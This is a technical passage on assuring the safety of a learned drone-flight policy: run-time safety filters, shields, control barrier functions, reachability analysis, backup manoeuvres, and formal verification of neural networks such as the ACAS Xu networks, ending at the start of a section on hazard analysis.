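ASTM F3269, a standard from the American body ASTM International, describes this architecture for unmanned aircraft. On the valley drone, the filter would sit between the policy and the autopilot. A basic version repeats these steps several times a second:

1. The policy proposes a velocity.
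2. A monitor predicts where the drone will be at the next check if it follows that command.
3. The monitor works out whether a backup controller, such as one that brakes and hovers, could still keep the drone safe from there.
4. If it could, a switch passes the policy's command to the autopilot. Otherwise the switch hands control to the backup.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first edition of F3269 assumed a switch of this kind, and the second allows filters that adjust the command. The standard also covers several backups operating together, such as separate ones for avoiding other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones.

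None of these steps requires inspecting the network. The test in step 3 may be a few lines of conventional code, which engineers can trace to a requirement and test in the ordinary way, unlike a network with 200,000 weights. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes the benefit as the ability to isolate the unverified components. The evidence for the filter also stays valid when the developer retrains the policy.

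With a safety filter, engineers still have to trust the sensors, the position estimate, the monitor, the switch, the backup, the autopilot and the computer that runs them. If the network shares a processor with the monitor, the monitor must keep running even if the network's program freezes.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. A filter protects only against hazards for which someone has defined a boundary. Any weakness in the filter is also more likely to cause a crash when the policy is bad.

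### The distance needed to stop

A drone that has not yet hit anything may already be unable to avoid a crash, like a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the *constraint set*, the states that currently break no safety rule, from the *safe set*, the states from which a controller can keep the drone within the constraint set indefinitely. The filter has to keep the drone in the safe set.

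Suppose the valley drone is flying towards a tree at 10 m/s, and its backup can brake at 4 m/s². Sensing and reacting take 0.3 seconds, and the position estimate may be wrong by 2 metres. The distance it needs is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}+vt+e=\frac{10^2}{2\times4}+10\times0.3+2=12.5+3+2=17.5\ \text{metres}$$

Here v is the speed, a the deceleration, t the delay and e the position error. The backup must take over while the edge of the drone is still at least 17.5 metres from the tree. If the position estimate refers to the drone's centre, the developer has to add 0.75 metres. At the top speed of 15 m/s, the distance is almost 35 metres.

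With a safety filter, "the drone will not hit a tree" becomes a claim about speed, braking, delay, position error and detection range. Engineers can measure all of these on the real aircraft, so the claim is much easier to check than one about the policy's decisions, and it is easier to see how it can fail.

If a tailwind cuts the deceleration to 3 m/s², the drone needs 21.7 metres to stop. With the filter still set to 17.5 metres, it could hit the tree at 5 m/s. If a gust also pushes the drone to 12 m/s just as braking begins, it needs 29 metres.

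Late detection is worse because the filter's logic can't make up for it. If the sensor doesn't detect a thin dead branch until the drone is 12 metres away, the position error and delay leave 7 metres for braking, and the drone hits the branch at 6.6 m/s. The drone has to fly slowly enough to stop within the distance at which its sensor detects obstacles, which here means no faster than 7.8 m/s. The laser scanner in the simulated forest study described earlier has a range of 4 metres, which would limit the valley drone to about 3 m/s.

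The claim is only as reliable as these assumptions. If the policy flies too fast towards a tree ten times an hour, and the sensor detects one tree in a thousand too late, the drone will hit a tree about once every 100 flight hours, even if the filter's code has no errors. That rate is ten times the SAIL III allowance for losses of control from all causes.

### Switching to a backup

In the simplest design, the *Simplex architecture*, either the policy or the backup has full control. Auto GCAS works this way, with the pilot in place of the policy.

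The monitor can find the safe set *explicitly* or *implicitly*. An explicit monitor uses a region that engineers calculated in advance, such as every combination of speed and distance that satisfies the braking formula. An implicit monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the drone's current state at every check. The implicit method suits flight in a forest because engineers don't have to calculate a safe region for every arrangement of trees.

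The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts, and it tests only a series of points along the path. At 10 m/s, testing a point every half second leaves 5 metres between points, so the simulation can miss a tree trunk. The developer needs closer points or wider margins around the obstacles.

The designer must also decide when the policy gets control back. An *unlatched* filter returns it as soon as the danger has passed. If the danger was a tree and the policy keeps steering toward it, the drone will repeatedly brake and accelerate, a behavior called *chatter*. A *latched* filter keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as two seconds of steady hovering or a pilot's approval.

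Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to learn when to switch from a drone's autopilot to a backup. In their simulation, an ordinary autopilot flew a six-rotor drone along a fixed route inside a box-shaped permitted volume. The backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, and the switch was permanent. The researchers made the random winds strong enough to blow the drone out of the box on about a quarter of flights without a backup.

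The learned switch used nine features: three distances to the edge of the box, three components of the drone's speed, two of wind speed, and whether the parachute was open. It lost one point for leaving the box and a smaller, adjustable amount for opening the parachute. At first, the switch opened the parachute on every training flight, probably because its starting weights were random. Lazarus and colleagues fixed this by estimating the starting weights from flights with a simpler switch, which opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a set distance of the edge.

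In the plotted results, the learned switch consistently gave a better balance between staying in the box and avoiding unnecessary parachute openings. This makes sense because a drone near the edge may be flying safely away from it. However, the result comes from one route in one simulator, and the switch guarded a controller that was not an RL policy.

The design also puts a learned component in the switch, the part that engineers are supposed to trust. Using a weighted sum instead of a neural network limits this problem, because an engineer can read every weight. Someone still has to show that the switch opens the parachute in time with those weights.

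Opening the parachute still counts as a loss of control under SORA, so this backup reduces the harm from each loss but not how often losses happen. A backup that brakes, hovers and then lets the search continue can make losses of control less frequent.

### Shielding with a discrete model

A *shield* uses a simplified model of the flight with a finite number of states. Before the flight, a program finds every state from which a collision may be unavoidable. During the flight, the shield blocks any action that could lead to one of those states.

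Suppose the model divides the distance to a tree into cells. The drone can move up to three cells per step, and its speed can change by at most one cell per step each time. The program first removes states where every action causes an immediate collision, such as speed 2 with no free cells left. It then removes states where every action leads to a collision or an already removed state. Speed 3 with two free cells is removed in this step, because braking would leave the drone at speed 2 with no free cells. The program repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states show that a drone at speed 3 needs three free cells to stop.

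The model represents gusts and helicopters as moves that the drone can't control. The program keeps a state only if the drone has an action in that state that is safe whatever those moves are.

Shields work well for policies that choose from a short list of actions. The wildfire policy from Webb and colleagues could hover or fly in one of six directions. If a shield blocked one direction, the policy could take its next-best choice and continue the mission, whereas a simple switch would stop the drone.

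The difficulty is the number of states. With 10-metre cells, a search area 2 km square and 100 metres high has 400,000 positions. Adding a helicopter that could be anywhere in the same space gives 160 billion pairs of positions, before counting speeds. Developers can use larger cells or model only the drone's surroundings, but the guarantee holds only if the model covers every real movement. If a gust can carry the drone two cells and the model allows for only one, the drone may enter a state the shield was meant to prevent.

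RL researchers also use shields during training, as Hobbs and colleagues note. This prevents crashes while the policy learns, but the policy can learn unsafe behavior. If the shield always stops the drone before it hits a tree, the policy never loses reward for flying at trees. The developer can subtract reward for each intervention, and should record how often the finished policy needs the shield.

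### Control barrier functions

A switch replaces the learned controller's whole command even when a small change would be enough. A *control barrier function* lets the filter find the safe command closest to the original.

The developer chooses a function h(x) of the drone's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The drone moves according to

$$\dot{x}=f(x)+g(x)u$$

where u is the command, f is how the state would change without it, and g is the effect of the command. The filter accepts a command only if

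$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)+\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)\ge0$$

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The drone may therefore approach the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly as it gets closer, and it can't cross.

At each check, the filter solves a small optimisation:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above}$$

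U is the set of commands the drone can physically carry out. If the policy's command meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged.

For example, let h be the distance to the edge of a safety margin around a tree, and let α(h) be 0.5h. Ten metres from the margin, the drone may approach it at no more than 5 m/s. If the policy then commands 9 m/s towards the tree and 8 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the tree to 5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the drone passes the tree and continues its search.

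This example wrongly assumes that the drone can change speed instantly. Following the limit from 10 m/s requires a deceleration of 5 m/s², but the drone can manage only 4 m/s². A limit of 0.4h solves this, but the filter then slows the drone more gradually, starting 25 metres from the margin instead of the 12.5 metres needed for full braking.

*TRUST-UP*, by Deng, Lyu and colleagues, uses a filter of this type to correct an RL policy that follows a moving target. The filter enforces three limits: a minimum distance from obstacles and other drones, a maximum distance from the target so that the sensors don't lose it, and a cap on control effort. Deng and colleagues argue that drones should keep further from people than from objects, because a last-second dodge looks like a loss of control to the person nearly hit. This probably applies to lost and injured walkers too.

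The simulation had two pursuing drones, two targets and two spherical obstacles, but no people. The required minimum distance was 0.5 units in all cases. In one test, the pursuers were 0.28 units apart without the filter and 0.52 units apart at the same moment with it. The optimisation took 0.60 milliseconds on average, down from 0.70 for an earlier filter, so it should easily fit between commands.

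The comparison was easy to win because the policy had trained without obstacles or disturbances and was then tested with both. The drones also had synchronised estimates of each other's positions, which a real team flying behind a ridge may not have. Two simulated scenarios are far too little evidence for Deng and colleagues' claim that the system achieves the guarantees required for airworthiness certification.

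Their proof also has an important gap, because it deals with only one active limit at a time and assumes that some command always satisfies all three. The cap on control effort rises in emergencies, which helps only if the motors have the extra power. The proof also assumes that the filter runs continuously, but the simulation applied it every 0.1 seconds. A drone at 10 m/s travels a metre in that time, so the margin has to include that distance.

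### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* calculates every state the drone could reach under any winds and errors within stated limits. The filter allows a command only if none of those states is a collision.

In the braking example, suppose the wind can raise or lower the deceleration by 1 m/s². The drone will then stop between 10 and 16.7 metres after it starts braking, so the filter requires a clear path of 16.7 metres plus the allowance for delay and position error. This handles the tailwind that made the fixed 17.5-metre rule fail, but only if the wind stays within the stated limits. Wider limits leave the drone fewer places to fly.

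Engineers can also calculate in advance every state from which the worst permitted wind could force a crash. They work backwards from the collisions, usually by solving the Hamilton–Jacobi equations on a grid. In flight, the filter only has to look up the drone's current state in the stored results. The grid grows as quickly as the shield's model when variables are added, so this method works best with few of them.

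In *Learning Safe, Optimal, Real-Time Flight Interaction with Deep Confidence-enhanced Reachability Guarantee*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Hong Kong Polytechnic University apply a forward check to a simulated drone flying through a moving, rotating gate. An RL policy chooses when and in what position the drone passes through the gate, and a conventional planner then calculates the path. A second neural network estimates how uncertain the drone's future states are, and the check tests whether the resulting region of possible states touches an obstacle.

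Averaged over three levels of sensor noise, 99.87% of test flights avoided a collision and 96.60% reached the goal. For another method that combined RL with a barrier function, the figures were 94.07% and 72.40%. Each decision took about 20 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which would leave enough time at five commands a second even if the onboard computer were several times slower.

The results table covers 500 flights at each noise level, so 99.87% means two collisions in 1,500 flights. Each flight lasted only about five seconds, so the rate is about 0.9 collisions per flight hour. The gate was a deliberately hard test, but the high percentage is weak evidence of whether a drone could meet a SAIL target.

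The method would also need a backup before the developer could use it as an in-flight filter on the valley drone, because when its check finds a possible collision, it only ends the training episode and subtracts points. If the network that estimates uncertainty gives too small an estimate, a dangerous path will pass the check. A fixed, conservative limit based on flight measurements would be easier to justify.

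### When the position is wrong

A filter that has the wrong position for the drone can fail to prevent a crash or can cause one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation failure that makes Auto GCAS roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, the system checks that its components are still sending signals and that the signals have plausible values. It does not start a recovery if a component it depends on has failed.

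When Auto GCAS stands down, a trained pilot is normally still flying the jet. Standing down would be dangerous on the search drone because the learned policy would be flying without a safety filter. If the filter can't trust its inputs, it should therefore also take control away from the policy and switch to a backup that needs less information, such as levelling and slowing the drone using only motion sensors.

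Some errors pass a plausibility check. If reflected satellite signals shift the drone's estimated position by ten metres, a filter that compares that position with a map of trees starts braking 7.5 metres from the trunk instead of 17.5, and the drone hits the tree at 8 m/s. A laser or radar sensor avoids this problem because it measures the distance to the tree without relying on the estimated position or the map.

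The edge of the permitted volume is invisible, so the drone can't measure its distance to it directly. The filter instead needs a realistic estimate of the drone's position error and should widen its margin as that error grows. A second position source, such as camera-based motion tracking, could reveal a sudden shift in the satellite position estimate. Two satellite receivers on the same drone would probably receive the same reflected signals and give the same wrong position.

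### When no command is safe

Sometimes the limits contradict each other, for example when a helicopter approaches the drone from one side and the edge of its permitted volume is on the other. The optimisation in a barrier filter then has no solution, and software not designed for this may freeze or repeat its last command.

A safety filter works best when it acts early enough to keep the drone out of states where no command satisfies every limit. If the developer calculates the safe set with all the limits together, a drone inside that set always has at least one command that keeps it inside, as long as the assumptions hold. Checking each limit separately doesn't guarantee this, because the only safe move for one limit may violate another.

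Another remedy is for the filter to save each safe path to a hover that it finds, so it can follow that path if the next check finds none. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this allows an untrusted program to propose the paths, provided that a trusted monitor checks each one. However, a saved path doesn't account for obstacles that have appeared since it was checked, such as an approaching helicopter.

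The filter also needs an order of priority for when these measures fail. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture deals with the most urgent danger first, much as a human pilot would. It may let the aircraft leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids the ground and stays within the area, but it costs much more to develop.

On the valley flight, the filter should protect people and crewed aircraft first, keep the drone inside the permitted volume second, and protect the drone itself last. Leaving the volume is a loss of control, but it is better than hitting the helicopter. The filter shouldn't routinely relax safety margins around people, and Deng and colleagues object to relaxing them at all. But if every available command breaks the margin, passing 8 metres from someone is still better than passing at 2, and the filter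 can't select the safer command if it only returns "no solution".

### Choosing a backup that stays safe

People often treat hovering and landing as safe by definition. They are safe only in the right place:

| Backup | Useful when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and hover | The obstacle is not moving | A helicopter is approaching, or the battery is nearly empty |
| Retrace the last part of the route | The drone has just flown through clear air | Another drone is following |
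| Descend and land | Crewed aircraft are near | There is fire, water or a person below |
| Return to the launch point | The radio link has failed and the route is clear | The route crosses a ridge or the helicopter's approach |
| Stop the motors and open a parachute | The drone can no longer control its flight | Wind could carry it onto a road or into a fire |

A drone descending by parachute at 5 m/s from 100 metres in a 10 m/s wind drifts 200 metres, twice the width of the simplest ground risk buffer. Lazarus and colleagues modelled only the parachute's vertical drag, so their results do not show where the drone would land in such a wind.

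A single fixed backup manoeuvre can't cover the whole valley, so the filter should continually check several and act before the last one stops being available. An air-to-air version of the F-16 system already checks nine manoeuvres, and some experimental versions for small drones check three or more. A short list of simple manoeuvres is easier to test than a program that computes a new escape each time, and it lets the crew predict what the drone will do.

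This restricts where the policy may search. In the earlier helicopter example, the drone had 34 seconds after the warning, and descending took 20 of them. That leaves 14 seconds to reach a clearing, so at 10 m/s the drone must stay within about 140 metres of one. The mission planner needs to know this limit before the flight, since large parts of a dense wood may be out of reach.

Over a wildfire, landing straight down may destroy the drone and start another fire outside the burned area. Climbing may take the drone into the path of an air tanker. It is usually better for the drone to leave along an agreed route to a landing place the crew has checked, while the incident commander keeps other aircraft off that route. The crew has to update the plan as the fire moves, because a landing place that was safe at take-off may be burning half an hour later.

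### Several drones at once

A filter that treats other drones as stationary obstacles will brake too late. Two valley drones flying towards each other at 10 m/s each need 17.5 metres to stop, so they must start braking at least 35 metres apart. If they share positions over a radio link with a one-second delay, they need another 20 metres.

Stopping also works only if both drones do it. If one drone's filter has failed, that drone can fly into the other even though the other's filter has correctly made it hover. Two drones can also dodge to the same side, or block each other's way out of a narrow part of the valley.

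The simplest remedy is to assign each drone its own area or height band, with a gap large enough for position errors and backup manoeuvres. The plan must also cover emergencies. A drone that descends to avoid a helicopter may pass through the band below, so the lower drone has to descend first or move aside. Fixed right-of-way rules can determine which drone moves without negotiation over the radio.

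If the drones must share airspace, each filter can be designed for the worst case, in which the other drones turn towards its own at full speed. This works without a radio link, but it requires margins so large that the team may lose much of the benefit of using several drones. Sharing planned paths allows smaller margins, but the filters should return to the larger margins, or separate the drones, as soon as the messages stop.

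### Filters that stop the search

A filter can be so cautious that the drone can't do its job. If the position error is up to 2 metres on either side, the filter has to keep the 1.5-metre-wide drone out of any gap narrower than 5.5 metres, even if the walker is lying just beyond it. False alarms add to the problem, because a monitor that checks five times a second and wrongly intervenes once in 10,000 checks will stop the drone almost twice an hour.

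The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to make the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover, by which point an alert pilot would already have acted.

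A search drone's developer can record how often the filter intervenes, how much it changes each command and how close the drone was to a hazard at the time. Frequent interventions far from any obstacle suggest that the filter's safety margins are too wide. If most interventions happen close to trees, the policy probably needs more training.

If a missing walker's most likely location is just outside the permitted volume, the policy may keep steering the drone towards it while the filter holds the drone at the edge until the battery runs low. After the filter has intervened there a few times, the software should mark the location as unreachable, alert the crew and search somewhere else. The crew can then request a larger volume or send people on foot.

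A crew that thinks the missing walker is dying will be tempted to switch off a filter that keeps stopping the drone. Auto GCAS has an off switch, which helped pilots trust it, and a mode with smaller margins for low flying. A search drone could also have a mode with smaller margins, if the developer has tested them at a lower speed. Its off switch should turn off the learned policy as well as the filter.

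## Formal verification of the trained network

In formal verification, a program analyzes the trained network and tries to prove that its output is acceptable for every input in a chosen region. Testing can't prove this, because even a million test inputs leave gaps between them. A safety filter, by contrast, limits the harm a bad command can do, regardless of how the network works inside.

The claim has a simple form:

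$$\forall x\in X:\quad N(x)\in Y$$

N is the trained network with its weights frozen, X is the region of inputs, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. On the valley drone, X might be every situation with a tree less than 10 metres ahead, and Y every command that makes the drone approach the tree at less than 4.5 m/s. The program can check such a requirement against the whole network, even though engineers can't trace it to individual weights.

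The program may find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time. A counterexample is an exact input, so the developer can replay it and add it to the training data.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network has one input, the distance x to a tree, which lies between 0 and 10 metres. Its output y is the speed towards the tree in m/s. Both neurons replace negative results with zero, so engineers call them rectified linear units (ReLUs):

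$$h_1=\max(0,\,x-2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x-6),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

We want to prove that y never exceeds 4.5.

*Bound propagation* passes the input range through the network one layer at a time. Since x − 2 lies between −2 and 8, h₁ lies between 0 and 8, and h₂ lies between 0 and 4. This gives y an upper bound of 8 − 0 = 8, which is too high to prove anything. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same distance. h₁ reaches 8 only when x is 10, and there h₂ is 4, not 0.

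Better tools keep x in the formula by bounding each neuron with straight lines. Over this range, h₁ is at most 0.8x, and h₂ is at least α(x − 6) for any α between 0 and 1. Therefore

$$y\le 0.8x-\alpha(x-6)$$

With α = 0, the bound is 8 again. With α = 1 it is 6, and the best choice, α = 0.8, gives 4.8. This is much closer, but still above 4.5.

A *complete* solver, one that always reaches an answer given enough time, removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. Here it can split at 6 metres, where the second neuron switches on:

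- Below 6 metres, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is less than 4, so y is less than 4.
- From 6 metres up, both neurons are on, so y = (x − 2) − (x − 6) = 4.

The property holds in both cases, so the proof is finished.

A network with n such neurons could need up to 2ⁿ cases, but a split often settles many other neurons too, as it did in the second case. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools now mostly work this way, using graphics processors to compute bounds and splitting where the bounds are too loose.

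### ACAS Xu

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a system that gives an unmanned aircraft turning advice when another approaches. Its developers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, the kind of problem RL is used to solve. Because they had a model of how the aircraft move, they could compute the best advice for each situation in advance instead of learning it by trial and error. The resulting decision table took up more than 2 GB, a lot of memory for certified avionics.

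Researchers compressed the table into 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. Their solver extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs it, and splits into cases only if the same neuron keeps needing repairs. Some of the results were:

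| Property | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low is good) | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
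| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested | |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

The team later decided that the second property was wrong and its 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The last failure was a real disagreement with the original table, and the team planned to fix it by retraining.

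Verification has become much faster since then. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu checks, some of which originally took days.

None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested collision avoidance directly. They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft were at the same height and within 500 feet of each other, to see whether an encounter could lead there. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the networks on each one.

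Even assuming perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, they found collisions, including some with the original networks and no rounding. They could prove the rounded system safe only by restricting the speed of the aircraft it protected.

These results show that a network can pass sensible checks of single decisions and still fail to prevent a collision. Its advice can change every second, so a turn that is reasonable now may be useless if the next advice reverses it. The networks were early prototypes, so the collisions aren't evidence against the later standardised ACAS Xu.

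### The tables that became a standard

The ACAS Xu networks remained a research benchmark, while the standardised system uses a set of tables that now total about 5 GB. EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) describes the algorithms that track other aircraft and choose the manoeuvre.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, with the FAA, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, according to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. It made its first test flights at Griffiss Airport in New York state, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (2018). ASTM International announced that a committee of RTCA, which publishes DO-178C, would write the minimum performance standard for ACAS sXu. ASTM's specification for detecting and avoiding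 aircraft, *ASTM F3442/F3442M-23* (2023), treats ACAS sXu as a reference architecture.

This is encouraging for RL, because an optimiser computed these tables. It worked from a model of encounters and a set of costs, which can be wrong in the same ways as a simulator and a reward. But a table has a finite number of entries, and engineers can compare two copies entry by entry. They still need other evidence that the model and costs were right, which for ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters.

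A developer could copy this approach for a small policy. Five inputs with 50 values each would make a table of about 312 million entries, which is manageable. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so a policy that takes images as input can't be converted to a table.

A system like ACAS sXu would be better than a trained policy at keeping the valley drone clear of the rescue helicopter, but the drone would still need a way to detect the helicopter.

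### Following the aircraft over time

Checking one decision at a time is *open-loop* verification. *Closed-loop* verification follows the network, the aircraft and the wind together:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\delta\,\bigl(F(x_t)+B\,N(x_t)+\varepsilon_t\bigr),\qquad \varepsilon_t\in E$$

Here x is the aircraft's state, δ is the time step, F describes how the aircraft moves without a command, and B describes the effect of the command. E contains every permitted disturbance, such as wind. The program uses reachability analysis to check that the aircraft cannot reach a collision state at any step. Some safety filters use the same method in flight.

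The two-neuron drone shows why this is hard. If it starts between 6 and 10 metres from the tree, follows its commands perfectly, and gets a new one every 0.2 seconds, it slows down as it approaches and never comes closer than 2 metres.

A program that tracks only the range of possible distances can't prove that the drone won't collide. It has to allow for a drone at the near end of the range receiving the fastest command, 4 m/s, even though only drones at least 6 metres away receive that command. The near end of the range therefore moves 0.8 metres closer at every step. After eight steps it is at −0.4 metres, and the program reports a possible collision that can't happen.

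Better tools preserve the link between position and command, or split the range into smaller pieces. Both take time. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared their tool, CLIPPER, with five others on a standard set of problems. CORA was its closest competitor:

| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
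| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Unicycle robot | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation, first version | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

The quadrotor's network had three layers of 64 neurons, and the flight lasted five seconds without wind. None of the six tools certified it, though two of them don't support the problem. The valley policy flies in wind and makes 9,000 decisions in a half-hour flight.

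Even a successful proof in this comparison would apply only at each time step. It could miss a collision with a tree trunk between steps, as could a safety filter that tests only points along a path. A developer would need to add a margin for these gaps or use a tool that covers continuous time, and results may differ between discrete and continuous time.

Researchers often make verification easier by simplifying the model of the aircraft. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a quadrotor model with six state variables and linear equations. Its network has two layers of 32 neurons and imitates a model predictive controller. This is a reasonable way to test a method, but a proof about a linear model applies to a real drone only if someone accounts for the differences between the model and the aircraft.

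A developer can also prove safety without following the flight step by step, by finding a safe set and proving that every state in it leads to another state in it. The proof then covers flights of any length. The barrier functions used in safety filters are based on this idea. The 2025 competition included nine control tasks of this type, with two to six state variables. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning Based Aerospace Controller* (2024) describes a related method, *k-induction*, which proves that a property that has held for k steps in a row will also hold at the next. The paper used it to prove that a controller eventually does what it should, but several other approaches based on reachable states failed to give the desired guarantees.

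Developers can also accept a probabilistic guarantee. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies conformal prediction to simulated quadrotors in two and three dimensions. This method uses sampled data to estimate how large the prediction errors may be. One version adds up the risk allowed at each step, so a 50-step flight with a 0.1% risk per step could have a total risk of 5%. That is far too high for the valley flight, and the figure would apply only to conditions like those sampled.

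### Training for easier proofs

Davies and Sagoo (2025), in *Towards Verification of Learning-Based UAS Trajectory Generation in Uncertain Environments*, propose training a drone's trajectory policy in stages, starting in simple surroundings and gradually adding complexity and uncertainty. They argue that this guides the policy towards safer, more predictable behaviour, which is easier to verify as conditions change. For the valley drone, the stages might be open ground in still air, then scattered trees, then dense woodland with gusts.

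This seems sensible for training, but it's less clear that it would help with formal proofs. A solver's work depends largely on how many neurons could be either on or off within the region, and there can be thousands of these even when the drone flies predictably. A developer could test the proposal by checking the same property after each stage and recording how long the proof takes. This would also show which new condition first makes the proof fail.

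Another option is to train the network for robustness, so that small changes in its inputs have little effect on its output. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, a case study of a gliding drone steered by a neural network, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) report that the training methods they investigated improved performance and robustness but were limited in scope.

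### Where the proof stops

Cameras cause the biggest problem, because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a tree 10 metres ahead. Researchers use narrower sets instead. One benchmark in the competition tests a vision network against camera movements as small as 0.01 millimetres, a distance the valley drone covers in less than a millionth of a second.

Another benchmark puts an image-generating network in front of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that control the rest of the picture. A solver can handle this, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained without images of snow, the proof doesn't cover snowy conditions.

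If a policy has memory, the region X must be larger, because it has to include everything the memory might contain. The developer must also verify the compressed version of the network that runs on the drone.

The aircraft model can also be wrong, and the guarantee, like a safety filter's, holds only while the wind stays within the assumed limits. Making E larger covers more weather but also enlarges the sets of reachable states, until the program can no longer prove anything.

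Verification checks only the properties that someone has written down. All ten ACAS Xu properties could have been true without anyone checking whether aircraft would collide. Finding missing properties takes hazard analysis and simulation.

The verification software can also give wrong results. Under one of the competition's two scoring rules, five of the seven tools gave at least two answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, a counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding leaves *Reluplex* without a full guarantee. A developer should therefore run at least two independent tools on any property the safety case depends on.

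### Claims within reach for the valley drone

Some properties don't need a proof. For example, a developer can cap the commanded speed at 15 m/s with a line of code.

A proof becomes realistic if the developer splits the policy into two networks. The first would turn camera images into a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the nearest obstacles, and the second, much smaller, would turn those numbers into a velocity. Current tools should be able to prove properties of the second network, for example that it always commands the drone to slow down when an obstacle is within stopping distance. The first network would still need testing, because the proof assumes that the numbers it produces are right.

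A short closed-loop proof may also be possible. The conventional autopilot lets the developer use a simpler model, with perhaps four variables for horizontal position and velocity. The developer could try to prove that, over the next five seconds, the drone will stop before hitting one tree if wind, braking and delay stay within measured limits. Five seconds covers 25 decisions, fewer than in several of the problems that CLIPPER solved. The network would have to be small. No tool could verify the quadrotor network, which has roughly 9,000 weights, compared with 200,000 in the valley policy.

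These proofs would be especially useful for a team that often retrains its policy. A new network would invalidate the old proof, but the team could rerun the checks overnight, far faster than it could repeat the test flights.

Formal verification cannot prove that the whole policy flies safely from camera images. It also cannot prove that the policy avoids the helicopter, because none of the policy's inputs indicate where the helicopter is.

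A successful proof rules out one kind of failure while its assumptions hold. To show that the drone meets the loss-of-control rate SAIL III requires, the developer still has to estimate how often those assumptions fail. If a gust exceeds the assumed limit once in a thousand flight hours and each such gust causes a crash, those crashes alone reach the maximum rate, even though the network never violates the proven property.

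## Simulation tests, hazard analysis and the number of runs needed

Developers use hazard analysis to list dangerous situations, including those that break the assumptions behind a proof or a safety filter. Simulated flights then help estimate how often the drone gets into these situations, but this takes far more flights than many published studies include.

### Hazards without a broken part

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking what happens if each part of a machine fails. This works for motors and batteries, but it can miss a policy that flies the drone towards a helicopter while every part is working. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which treats accidents as problems of control. Analysts ask which commands would be dangerous in which situations, whether or not anything has broken.

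Analysts first list the *losses* they want to prevent, such as the death of a helicopter crew. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as the drone flying within 500 metres of a helicopter. Strong wind is not a hazard because it belongs to the environment, and a cracked propeller is not one because it is only a possible cause of a hazard. A hazard must also be a state the drone never needs to be in to do its job, so "flying above woodland" would be a useless hazard for a drone that searches woods.

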